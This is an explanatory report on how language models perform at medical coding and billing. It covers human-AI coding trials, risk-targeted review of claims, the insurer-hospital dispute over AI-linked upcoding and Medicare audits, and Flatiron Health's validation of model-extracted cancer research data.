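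A model with mediocre scores can look competitive against that standard. *Large Language Models Improve Coding Accuracy and Reimbursement* covered 100 babies in a neonatal intensive care unit, none of whom needed help with breathing. Two neonatologists judged the diagnoses without knowing whether they came from the hospital's coders or a model. The coders were right 76.3% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 79.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o, from the same company, was right only 58.6% of the time, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice between the coders and o3-mini. The models chose from a standard list of newborn diagnoses, which is much shorter than the full ICD. Projected yearly revenue was 18% higher with o3-mini's correct diagnoses than with the coders', an increase that hospitals and insurers would view very differently.

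Surgery is harder to code. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) describes a comparison on 120 operative reports, published in July 2026 in the journal *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery - Global Open*. Two surgeons and two senior billing specialists set the reference codes. A report counted as correct only if every procedure code matched and there were no extra codes.

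| Coded by | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All 120 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| External professional auditors | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ProCode, a specialised tool | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The all-or-nothing rule lowers everyone's score. A coder who gets each code right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a set of four entirely right only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). The auditors also coded in a single pass and couldn't ask the surgeon questions, which coders can do in normal work. Under the same rule, GPT-5 got 43 reports right and the auditors got 51, a smaller gap than one might expect.

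ProCode's score is difficult to interpret. Its makers trained it on about 55,000 operative reports, the test reports came from the company's own pool, and six of the eight authors have ties to the company. A specialised tool probably beats a general chatbot here, as training on coded notes helped in the other tests, but the company's own data can't show how far ProCode beats professional coders at another hospital. Scoring also ignored modifiers, the short additions to a procedure code that often cause claims to be rejected.

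*Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery* describes a study in which an orthopaedic surgeon and an administrator labelled 800 real operative notes with 74 kinds of procedure. The 14 language models tested consistently scored higher than the administrator, by up to 10 points. This is a good result for the models, although the administrator's labels may be a weak standard for comparison.

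In these comparisons, the model and the human coder each work alone. Hospitals that buy coding software mostly have the model suggest codes, which a coder then accepts or changes.

### Two trials of coders working with suggestions

Dai and colleagues ran the larger trial at Kaohsiung Medical University's hospital in Taiwan from October to December 2024. They enrolled eleven certified coders, but one, who was close to retirement, refused the new interface and left. The other ten coded real discharge summaries for 13 weeks, and 10,688 records passed the quality checks.

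Each week, a schedule assigned each coder to work either manually or with suggestions from one of three models. The oldest, HAN, was a neural network that predated large language models. PubMedGPT-2 was a small language model for biomedical text, and BioMistral was an open model with 7 billion parameters that the team had trained on the hospital's own records. Coders knew when they had AI help but not which model provided it. The software timed each record from when the coder opened the coding screen until they pressed save.

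Coding was faster with each of the three models than by hand, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN. The abstract reports that accuracy was maintained, but the article compares the models' codes with the coders' codes. It doesn't compare the codes people saved with AI help to those they saved without it.

Oddly, the model that saved coders the most time was much less accurate than the best one. On the trial's records, BioMistral had an F1 of at least 0.75, PubMedGPT-2 had 0.53 and HAN had only 0.22, yet even HAN made coders faster. Coders might save time because bad suggestions are quick to dismiss, because a list of codes is a useful starting point even when half of it is wrong, or because they check less. The times alone can't distinguish these explanations, and less checking is the one that matters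 for a bill.

Factors other than the models may also have affected coding times. Three of the four workflows used AI, so under a balanced schedule about 75% of records would have been coded with AI help each month. The actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. If the hospital coded the same number of records each month, about two-thirds of the manually coded ones date from October, when the coders were new to the trial. The team did not adjust for the week and cautions against reading the savings as purely causal. A national change of ICD version ended the trial before the rotation was complete. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results because they treated all 10,688 records as independent, although only ten people coded them.

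Coders liked BioMistral best, according to 1,947 short surveys that appeared at random while they worked. Coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than more experienced ones, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that experienced coders use the model's output to confirm their own judgment, while less experienced coders may not know when to trust it.

The Scandinavian trial was smaller and more artificial, but it did measure accuracy. Chomutare and colleagues tested Easy-ICD, which suggests five to seven codes for a discharge summary. It combines a language model trained on Swedish hospital records with a simpler text-matching method. It covers only the 415 codes for diseases of the digestive system. Fifteen coders from Norway and Sweden completed the test online, each coding 20 Swedish summaries. Nine coded ten long summaries (307 words on average) by hand and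 then ten short ones (166 words) with the tool. The other six used the tool on the long summaries and coded the short ones by hand.

| | Median time by hand | Median time with tool | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long notes | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

The tool saved an estimated 123 seconds on a typical long note, or 46% (95% confidence interval 81 to 164 seconds). On short notes it was an estimated 11 seconds slower, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains in accuracy could also be due to chance. On long notes, the data are consistent with the tool making coders anywhere from 11 points less accurate to almost 20 points more accurate. One senior Swedish coder set the correct answers and could consult a Norwegian colleague on difficult cases.

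The tool may appear to help with long notes and not with short ones partly because of who was in each group. Six of the nine people who coded the long notes by hand were Norwegians reading Swedish, compared with one of the six who coded them with the tool. The two languages are close, but Norwegians probably take longer to read Swedish, which would make the tool look better on long notes and worse on short ones.

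A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the first group was slower than the second by a constant factor *g*, and the tool multiplied everyone's time by a factor *t*, whatever the length of the note. The medians then give

*g* ÷ *t* = 270 ÷ 121.5 ≈ 2.22 and *g* × *t* = 119 ÷ 101.5 ≈ 1.17,

so *g* is about 1.6 and *t* about 0.73. In other words, a tool that saves 27% on every note, used by one group that is 60% slower than the other, would produce the same four medians. The published reading could still be right. Fifteen people in two unequal groups are too few to tell.

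Neither trial shows what happens when the model's suggestion is wrong. A useful test would split the records by whether the suggestion was right and compare the final codes with those of unaided coders. If coders given a wrong suggestion do worse than coders given none, the tool is causing billing errors that coders would otherwise have avoided. Easy-ICD's logs recorded which suggestions people accepted, changed or ignored, but the paper doesn't report results separately for right and wrong suggestions. Neither trial looked at payments. Both tested purpose-built coding models, so they are weak evidence about coders working with the large general-purpose models now on sale.

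Both trials suggest that a model's own accuracy is the wrong basis for a billing threshold, because the hospital submits the codes that the coder has signed, which can be better or worse than the model's. A model with an F1 of 0.6 and a careful coder might produce better bills than a model with an F1 of 0.8 and a coder who accepts its codes without checking them, so a hospital has to test the model and coder together.

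### Checking the bills with the most money at stake

An F1 score counts every wrong code equally. Suppose two systems each code 100 hospital stays in Taiwan. The first enters the wrong knee on ten claims. The second leaves out a complication on four, and each omission lowers the DRG weight by 0.5. The first system makes more errors, but they don't change the payment. They may still cause trouble with the insurer and spoil the data for a study of knees. At 53,632 New Taiwan dollars per unit of weight, the second system's omissions cost the hospital 4 × 0.5 × 53,632, or about 107,000 New Taiwan dollars.

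Chen and colleagues, whose study supplied the Taiwanese payment rate, tried to build consequences of this kind into the score. They used records from a Boston hospital and kept 19,827 stays for testing. Like BioBERT in the Tennessee study, their coding model, PLM-ICD, can't follow a prompt and learns the task from tens of thousands of coded records. It was the best of the six trained models they compared on the full list of codes, with an F1 of 0.59. Three small open language models, given only a prompt, all scored below 0.02 on 200 stays, which is little evidence of how larger ones would do.

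The team first gave each code a sensitivity. This is the average DRG weight of the stays in which the code appears, divided by the average weight of all stays. A code with a sensitivity of 2 tends to turn up in stays that pay twice the average. The risk score for one stay is then

risk = DRG weight × (sum of sensitivities of missed codes + 0.5 × sum of sensitivities of extra codes).

If a stay has a weight of 2, and the model misses one code with a sensitivity of 1.5 and adds two wrong codes, each with a sensitivity of 1, the score is 2 × (1.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 5.

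Next the team simulated a human reviewer who checks some share of the stays and replaces the model's codes with the right ones. They compared choosing stays at random, choosing those where the model was least confident, and choosing those with the highest estimated risk score. The table shows how much of the total risk score the review removes.

| Share of stays reviewed | Random | Lowest confidence | Highest estimated risk |
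| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 27.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 19.7% | 43.2% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 55.6% | 75.4% |

Choosing stays by estimated risk and reviewing 20% of them removed more than twice as much error as the other two methods. Perfect knowledge of where the errors were would have removed 47.4%, so the estimate was nearly as good as it could be. Sending the least confident cases to a person is a common way to let a model abstain, but here it did no better than choosing at random. Although the model's confidence was well calibrated, it measured how likely a code was to be wrong, not how much money the error involved.

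Real reviewers miss some errors. When the team assumed that they overlook 30% of the model's errors, the reduction fell by the same proportion, from 43.2% to 30.2%. Random review would remove about 14% of errors at that miss rate, or 20% if reviewers missed nothing. The simulation leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce when they change a correct code.

The reviewer's miss rate matters as much as the choice of which stays to review. A hospital can't get this rate from the model's test results and would have to measure it, for example by having a second coder recheck a sample of the reviewed claims.

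The risk score is high when errors occur in expensive stays, whether or not they change the payment, so it doesn't measure money lost. The team converted it to New Taiwan dollars using approximate Taiwanese weights and got 8.4 billion for the 19,827 stays, or about 424,000 per stay. That is nearly eight times what a stay with a weight of 1 would pay, and a hospital can't lose more on a bill than the bill is worth. The team describes the score as a measure of association and the conversion as a guide to the order of magnitude.

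Researchers took 20 codes with high sensitivity scores, removed each one from the stays where it was a secondary diagnosis, and ran the official US grouper again. Only six of the 20 removals changed the DRG of any stay. Removing the code for pneumonia caused by a ventilator, which has a sensitivity of 8.41, changed the DRG in none of its 114 stays. Removing the code for anaemia after acute blood loss, with a sensitivity of 3.77, changed it in 8.6% of 1,565 stays. A hospital with its own grouper could skip the sensitivities and check which stays would be paid differently if a doubtful code were dropped or added. That would be closer to what the billing office wants to know, though it would miss cases where two errors change the payment only in combination.

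The simulation also doesn't show that the other 80% of stays can go unchecked. PLM-ICD missed about seven of the average stay's 16 correct codes and added about five wrong ones. Reviewing a fifth of the stays leaves 57% of the risk score in place. The simulation compares targeted review with random review, but at most hospitals the alternative is a coder reading every record. Its result is more useful for deciding where to add a second check, or assign the most experienced coders, than for justifying the removal of the first check.

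The formula's weights also reflect the hospital's financial interests. Chen and colleagues penalize an extra code half as much as a missed one, because a missed code may cost the hospital revenue, while an extra one might only lead to an audit. An insurer would probably want to reverse the weights. About a third of the models' errors were extra codes in the right general area of medicine, and some of those would raise the payment on a real claim.

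## When coding errors favour the hospital: the dispute over bills and Medicare audits

A hospital and an insurer can look at the same accuracy score and disagree about whether a coding tool is safe, because the score doesn't show whether errors raise or lower the payment. For example, two hypothetical tools could each code 1,000 hospital stays and get 100 bills wrong by $2,000 each, with one tool always overbilling and the other always underbilling.

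| | Bills too high | Bills too low | Net overpayment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Tool B | 90 | 10 | $160,000 |

Both tools are 90% accurate, but Tool A's errors mostly cancel out while Tool B's add up. Over 100,000 stays, Tool A's net billing error would typically be about $200,000 in either direction, or $2 per stay. Tool B would overcharge by $16 million, or $160 per stay.

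A tool can end up like Tool B without anyone intending fraud. The risk score that Chen, Hsu and Chen built for Taiwanese bills counts an extra code half as heavily as a missed one. Suppose a hospital tunes a tool to minimize that score, and the tool is considering a code that has a probability *p* of being correct. Leaving the code out costs *p* on average, and entering it costs 0.5 × (1 − *p*). The tool should therefore enter the code whenever

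*p* > 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/3.

If the weights were reversed, as an insurer might prefer, the threshold would be 2/3. A code that is 50% likely to be correct would go on the bill under the hospital's weights but not under the insurer's.

Some products also look only for diagnoses to add, so their mistakes can raise a bill but will hardly ever lower one. Vendors sell software that scans a patient's record for additional billable diagnoses, and one vendor advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*).

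### The insurers' figures

Wennberg and colleagues' brief, published in March 2026, is about coding intensity, the number and severity of diagnoses billed per patient. They wrote it for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US insurers. Coding intensity was already rising when people did the coding. The brief cites a study of hospital stays from 2012 to 2016, in which payments rose without a matching rise in how ill patients were, and a federal inspector general's report that found a similar pattern in Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019.

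The team analysed commercial insurance claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. They called a stay complex if its DRG was in one of the higher-paid tiers for patients with complications or other illnesses. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest.

They then looked for a diagnosis whose treatment would also appear in the claims. They chose anaemia from blood loss after childbirth because hospitals bill blood transfusions under their own codes. The table shows the share of maternity stays with each code.

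| | Anaemia, spring 2022 | Anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 births at the fast-growing hospitals, 83 more women had the anaemia code by the end, but only four more had a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues conclude that the increase came from a change in coding rather than in the patients.

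The same figures partly support the hospitals. Those where use of the code grew quickly began at half the rate of the others, so nearly half of their increase (3.9 points of 8.3) brought them level with the others. Transfusion is also a poor test of whether the anaemia was real. Even at the hospitals where coding barely changed, at most one woman in seven with the code had a transfusion. Doctors usually treat milder cases with iron, which the analysis didn't count. A trade commentary, RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, calls the link between the code and a transfusion an assumption.

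Better evidence comes from the only chart review, a Blue Cross plan's audit of a hospital system that had raised its use of the code from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those charts were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the women who gave birth there in 2024 had the condition, and roughly one birth in five was wrongly given the code. The 4.7% ceiling is above the 2022 coding rate, so the hospitals may also have missed some real cases that year. The audit is good evidence that this kind of overcoding happens but weak evidence of how common it is. The insurer ran it itself, on one of the most extreme systems in the country, and the brief doesn't give the number of charts or the criteria.

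The cost estimates are much less solid than the chart audit. Wennberg and colleagues attribute $22 million to the extra anaemia codes in maternity care. In a press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing...*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that AI-enabled coding "may be tied to" $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. Wennberg's team compared only the anaemia codes with treatment, and those codes make up about 3% of the inpatient figure. The outpatient figure is more than 70% of the total, but the release gives no method for it and the brief covers only inpatient claims.

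Even the inpatient method would produce the same estimate if patients had really become sicker. Wennberg and colleagues calculated what the stays of 2024–2025 would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, and attributed the difference to more intensive coding.

In September the association published a second analysis, estimating that inpatient care cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). About $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses, the conditions billed alongside the main reason for a stay. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, codes for partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and codes for excess acid in the body by 33%. Anaemia codes also rose, again without more transfusions.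 The association pointed out that a single laboratory value can be enough to suggest such a diagnosis, which makes these conditions easy for software to find.

The $942 million and the $663 million cover overlapping periods and use different baselines, so adding them would count some spending twice. If the September estimate applies to all of the more than 100 million people Blue Cross companies cover, it comes to less than $5 per member per year.

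### What claims can't show

A claim lists diagnoses, procedures and charges, but not whether a person or a program proposed a code, and neither analysis identifies which hospitals had bought AI tools. Wennberg and colleagues infer the connection to AI from timing. They cite a 2024 federal survey in which nearly 33% of US hospitals reported using generative AI, a survey of 43 non-profit hospital respondents in which 45% were testing or using autonomous coding, and a list of vendor press releases.

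The brief's own chart doesn't fit that explanation well. The brief treats 2022–2023 as the baseline, before hospitals widely adopted AI. At the fast-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 54.2% between spring 2022 and the end of 2023, or about 1.2 points per quarter. It then rose to 59.8% by early 2025, or about 1.1 points per quarter. More than half of the increase came before the period in which AI is supposed to have caused it, and the pace didn't pick up afterwards. Some hospitals may have adopted the tools early, and AI could have sustained a trend that would otherwise have flattened.

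The association's staff were more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, its head of data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that the findings suggest AI is playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *BCBSA* (2026). Muoio (2026) reported in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said "there may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding (billing for a more serious condition than the patient has) more likely.

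A stronger study would record when each hospital started using a tool and compare the change in its codes with the change at hospitals that hadn't yet started. Clinicians would then read a random sample of the charts behind the added codes, without knowing whether software had proposed those codes. The comparison would show whether the tools add codes, and the chart review would show how many of the added codes are wrong.

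Some evidence comes from hospitals known to use AI. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology and isn't an insurer, concluded in October 2026 that AI billing tools and AI scribes are raising costs. (A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.) Bruce (2026) reported in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 in revenue per provider per month. That is about $12,000 a year, close to the $13,000 per clinician that one scribe vendor advertises. The extra revenue doesn't show that the codes were wrong, because it could come from additional visits or from work that doctors had always done but never billed.

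### The hospitals' answer

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It argues mainly that hospital patients are sicker than they used to be because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simple cases have moved to outpatient clinics. It also cites a rise of about 5% from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, a common measure of how ill a hospital's patients are.

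The case-mix index can't show whether patients became sicker, because it is the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients and the DRGs come from the codes. It would also rise if hospitals coded the same patients more aggressively. Neither ageing nor the move to outpatient care could plausibly have raised anaemia from 2.9% to 23.5% of births in two years at one hospital system while the rest of its market hardly changed. They are better explanations for the slow rise at the other 90% of hospitals.

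The other defence is that the old codes were incomplete. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), vendors describe their tools as a correction for years of under-documentation. HFMA (2026), the trade body for hospital finance staff, reported the same view from an expert on the providers' side. The neonatal study described earlier offers independent support, since o3-mini was about as accurate as the hospital's coders, yet its correct diagnoses would have brought in more revenue. Much of the extra billing could therefore be legitimate.

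A code can also be accurate without justifying extra payment. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and were previously missed by hospitals, but that some don't influence the patient's care. A slightly low blood count that nobody treats would be one example. An expert who checks only whether the patient had the condition would mark that code as correct, so the tool could score well on accuracy while the bill rose for no added care. The expert would also have to check whether anyone tested, treated or monitored the condition during the stay.

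The hospital association also accuses the insurers of the same behaviour. Its fact sheet describes insurers' programs that automatically lower the payment on a claim without anyone reading the medical record, and says these cuts are often reversed on appeal. Chalker replied that a clinician reviews every clinical denial. Errors by those programs favour the insurer, but they fall on different claims from the errors that favour hospitals. The two therefore don't cancel out, and a hospital that codes honestly could lose money while one that overcodes breaks even.

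The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, took neither side in July 2026. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) calls the overall effect of these tools on health spending uncertain and notes that few independent studies have tested their accuracy. It quotes one developer's figure of more than 95% accuracy at a system of five hospitals. As with the two invented tools, that figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors favoured the hospitals. Mehmet Oz, who runs the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs before it lowers them, as Hughes (2026) reported in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*.

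### How Medicare tests a diagnosis

CMS already has a procedure for finding unsupported codes that raise payment, but it applies to insurers, not hospitals. Private insurers run part of Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, under the name Medicare Advantage. CMS pays these insurers more for enrollees with more serious diagnoses, so they gain from extra codes. The hospital association cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

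The audits, called risk adjustment data validation, check a sample of enrollees under each contract. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules for 2020 payments, describes how CMS draws the sample. Two predictive models score enrollees by how much an audit is likely to reduce the payment for them. Only those in the top quarter on at least one model are eligible, and CMS samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 of them per contract, depending on how many are eligible. Earlier audits sampled only from the top tenth.

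The insurer then has to produce medical records for each sampled diagnosis. It may send at most two records per diagnosis group, and one valid record is enough to support the payment, according to *CMS update* by RISE, which runs training and events for health insurers. If no record supports the diagnosis, the payment for it was an overpayment.

The money at stake depends on projection, which means applying the error found in a sample to everyone the sample represents. Suppose 10,000 enrollees are eligible, and CMS samples 200 and finds an average overpayment of $300. The insurer would repay $60,000 without projection and $3 million with it. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* applies a 5% error rate to a contract worth $1 billion and gets $50 million. That calculation would need a sample that represents the whole contract,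 because an error rate from enrollees whom CMS picked as suspicious would be too high for the others.

Projection makes a large difference in real audits too. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, audits the same kind of payment separately from CMS. It examined high-risk diagnosis codes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama and found that the records did not support 247 of 271 sampled enrollee-years (one enrollee in one year). The overpayments in the sample came to $769,195, and the projected total for 2018 and 2019 was at least $7 million. The auditors sampled only codes they already suspected, so the 91% failure rate is little guide to the insurer's other codes.

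CMS may not be able to use projection in its own audits. A 2023 rule would have allowed it, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 25 September 2025. The ruling concerned CMS's rulemaking procedure and didn't address whether projection is sound, according to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025). The government appealed. Crowell & Moring reported that, as of 27 March 2026, CMS had designed the 2020 audits so that it could project the results but hadn't decided whether to do so or to recover only the overpayments found in the samples. Without projection, an insurer would repay money for at most 200 people per contract even if all its sampled codes failed, which would do little to deter errors that affect thousands.

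CMS is adding AI to the audits too. In May 2025 it announced plans to hire 2,000 coders to finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 and to give them AI tools. After insurers objected to the pace, CMS promised in a later memo, summarised by RISE, to evaluate the technology before using it and to have certified human coders make every decision about overpayment. Coders had the same role in the Taiwanese and Scandinavian trials, and it is still unclear how often they accept a wrong suggestion. An audit error could mean accepting a false code or rejecting a true one.

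The audits have a more basic limit, because they compare the code with the record. A note written by a doctor is separate evidence about the patient, but an AI scribe may now draft the note and a coding tool may then propose a diagnosis from it. If the scribe overstates a complaint and a busy doctor signs the note, the record will support the code and the audit will pass it. Auditors may be unable to check the note against the conversation, since GAO found that some scribes keep neither the recording nor the transcript. The chart audit of the maternity cases was stricter, because it checked whether the patients met the clinical criteria for anaemia.

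### The diagnosis that stays behind

A wrong code costs patients money when it raises premiums or their share of the bill. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells automation software to healthcare administrators, told CNBC that diagnoses from billing can also become part of a patient's medical record, and she worried that people trust AI-generated information too much. GAO lists both harm to patients and wrong payments as possible results of inaccurate notes and codes.

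A woman with a false code for anaemia from blood loss could arrive for her next birth with a record of heavy bleeding she never had, and her doctors could plan the delivery around it. A researcher who used claims from the fast-growing hospitals to count cases of anaemia after childbirth would find that they had tripled in three years. Audits don't fix either problem. An insurer that refunds an overpayment settles its account with the government, but someone at the hospital still has to find the diagnosis in the patient's chart and remove it.

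## A cancer research database built by language models

Researchers who distrust billing codes can instead buy data extracted from clinical notes. Flatiron Health, an affiliate of the drug maker Roche, sells such data on cancer patients. Its network holds more than five million patient records from over 280 US cancer practices, according to Cohen (2025), in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, a post by the company's head of oncology research. For about a decade, abstractors with a background in cancer nursing or cancer registries extracted the data by reading patients' charts. Language models now do this for datasets too large for people to read.

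Drug companies are the main customers. *High-quality, validated AI-enabled research* (Hankinson, 2026), another Flatiron post, lists three uses for the company's prostate cancer data: submissions to regulators, comparisons between treatments, and external control arms. If a cancer is rare, a company may give its drug to every patient in the trial and use an external control arm, a comparison group of similar patients from health records who got the usual treatment. The Tennessee team treated research as a use that tolerates errors, but a regulator may rely on this kind of research when deciding whether a drug can go on sale.

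These studies mostly measure lengths of time, such as how long patients live (overall survival) and how long they live without their cancer growing or spreading (progression-free survival). Both measures depend on dates, which the model in the heart registry test often got wrong.

Flatiron tests its extracted data with a method called VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data). Estevez, Singh and colleagues described it in a June 2025 preprint, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, and Estevez and colleagues published the journal version in March 2026. VALID builds on a framework the company proposed for older machine-learning software in *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* (2022). It scores each variable against extraction by people, looks for values that make no sense, and repeats analyses whose answers are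 already known.

### A model and two abstractors

For the first pillar, two abstractors read the same chart separately. One abstractor's answers become the reference standard, and Flatiron scores both the model and the other abstractor against them. The main result is the difference between those two scores.

The second abstractor is there because the first makes mistakes. Suppose each abstractor gets 95% of diagnosis dates right, the model gets 98% right, and their errors are independent. The model will then match the first abstractor on about 93% of charts (0.98 × 0.95), and the second abstractor will match the first on about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). A team with only one abstractor would report that the model was wrong on 7% of charts, when the true figure is 2%. The second abstractor's score lets the team see that the model did better than a person.

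Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer...*, applied the method to 373,524 US patients. At 30 minutes a chart, the time Klusty and colleagues' experts needed, reading them all would have taken more than 90 working years. Two abstractors each read a test set of 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 score was lower than the abstractors' by 2.10 percentage points for the first diagnosis and its date, 2.11 points for the diagnosis of metastatic cancer and its date, and 0.52 points for whether the cancer was hormone-sensitive or castration-resistant. Prostate cancer usually needs male hormones to grow, and doctors call it castration-resistant when it keeps growing despite treatment that suppresses them.

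The abstract gives these gaps but not the scores, and the importance of a gap depends on them. If the abstractors scored 97% and the model 95%, the model made two-thirds more errors than they did. If the scores were 75% and 73%, it made only 8% more, but both got about a quarter of the values wrong. Chance could also move the gap by about three points in either direction with scores near 90% on 500 patients, so the model could be as good as the abstractors or five points worse.

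Only this pillar would catch some errors, because finding them requires someone to open the charts. Suppose a scan first showed a patient's metastases in March, but the model entered June, when a clinic letter first mentioned them. June is before the patient's treatment and death, so nothing in the row looks wrong. If the model dated another patient's metastases three months too early, the two errors would nearly cancel out, and the survival curve for the whole group would hardly change.

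A disagreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of prostate scans, sorts disagreements into ambiguous records, mistakes by the annotator, and mistakes by the extraction software. Rewriting the prompt can fix only the software's mistakes. Ambiguous records limit the accuracy that any person or model could reach. Counting the disagreements in each group would show how much of a two-point gap is worth working on.

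The second abstractor can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. Flatiron's abstractors share the same training and written rules, and the company builds its prompts from those rules, so if a rule is badly designed, people and the model will both follow it and agree with each other. The company found an example in prostate cancer. Its usual rule counted a cancer as having progressed only when a clinician had written that it was getting worse. Oncologists also follow prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that often rises as the cancer grows. Magee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Customization of a Large Language Model Approach...*, added PSA results and found that, depending on the stage of treatment, between 20% and 36% of patients had at least one progression that only the PSA values showed, and that a model following the old rule perfectly would therefore have missed.

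The wider rule, which includes progressions found through PSA alone, may not be better for every study, though. Patients changed treatment or died after 41% to 57% of the first progressions that clinicians documented, but after only 23% to 33% of those found through PSA alone. Including PSA also shortens measured progression-free survival, so a drug company comparing a trial with Flatiron's data would have to use the same definition in both.

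### Values that can't be right

The second pillar is a set of automatic checks, for example for events in an impossible order. These checks can find errors that the first pillar counts as correct answers. Flatiron's UK team accepts a date as correct if it is within 30 days of the reference. Suppose doctors diagnosed a patient's cancer on 10 March and started treatment on 15 March, but the model takes the diagnosis date from a letter of 20 March. The date still counts as correct, and the ten-day error makes almost no difference to a survival curve measured in years. But the database now shows treatment starting before diagnosis, so a study of patients treated after diagnosis would exclude this patient. Cohen describes the same problem in the company's data, where dates that were off by a few days put events out of sequence.

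Other checks compare the treatment recorded for whole groups of patients with normal medical practice. Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Validation of Accuracy...*, tested a dataset of 13,901 UK patients with prostate cancer. Surgeons rarely remove the prostate once the cancer has spread. In the model's data, 0.3% of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis had the operation, compared with 15.2% of those whose cancer spread later. If the model had often mixed up the two groups, the first figure would have been much higher.

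In the US check, the share of patients with more than one line of treatment for metastatic hormone-sensitive cancer was 3.3 percentage points higher in the model's data than in the abstractors'. A second line is unusual at this stage, because a cancer that gets worse on the first has generally become castration-resistant. Magee and colleagues counted about 72,000 patients who had received first-line treatment at this stage, so if the difference applied to all of them, about 2,400 would have an extra line. The model may have split one treatment into two or missed the point at which the cancer became resistant, or the two datasets may contain different kinds of patients. Somebody would have to read a sample of the charts to find out which explanation is right. Automatic checks also can't find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

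### Repeating a known analysis

Cohen gives an example of an error that the first two pillars would miss. A model may be accurate on diagnosis dates and on oral drugs in general, but not on one drug. Suppose 3% of patients take a new tablet and the model misses it 40% of the time. In a test set of 500 patients, 15 take the tablet and the model misses six of them, which lowers recall for the whole group by about one point. A missing drug leaves a blank, which a check for impossible values would not flag. But if the model mostly misses patients who died soon after starting the tablet, because few of their notes mention it, patients on the drug will appear to live longer than they really do. A researcher who already knows how long these patients usually survive would notice.

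For the third pillar, Flatiron therefore runs the same analysis on the model's data and on data from abstractors or another source. These are the median survival times for the two prostate datasets, in months, with 95% confidence intervals. All the patients had castration-resistant metastatic cancer. The drugs in the first and third rows block the effect of male hormones on the cancer. PARP inhibitors interfere with DNA repair, and taxanes are chemotherapy drugs.

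| Patients | Model's data | Abstractors' data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, hormone-blocking drug as first line | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| US, PARP inhibitor as second line | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |
| UK, hormone-blocking drug | 44.8 (41.5–47.8) | 42.3 (38.7–47.8) |
| UK, taxane | 37.1 (33.3–42.0) | 37.0 (33.1–44.6) |

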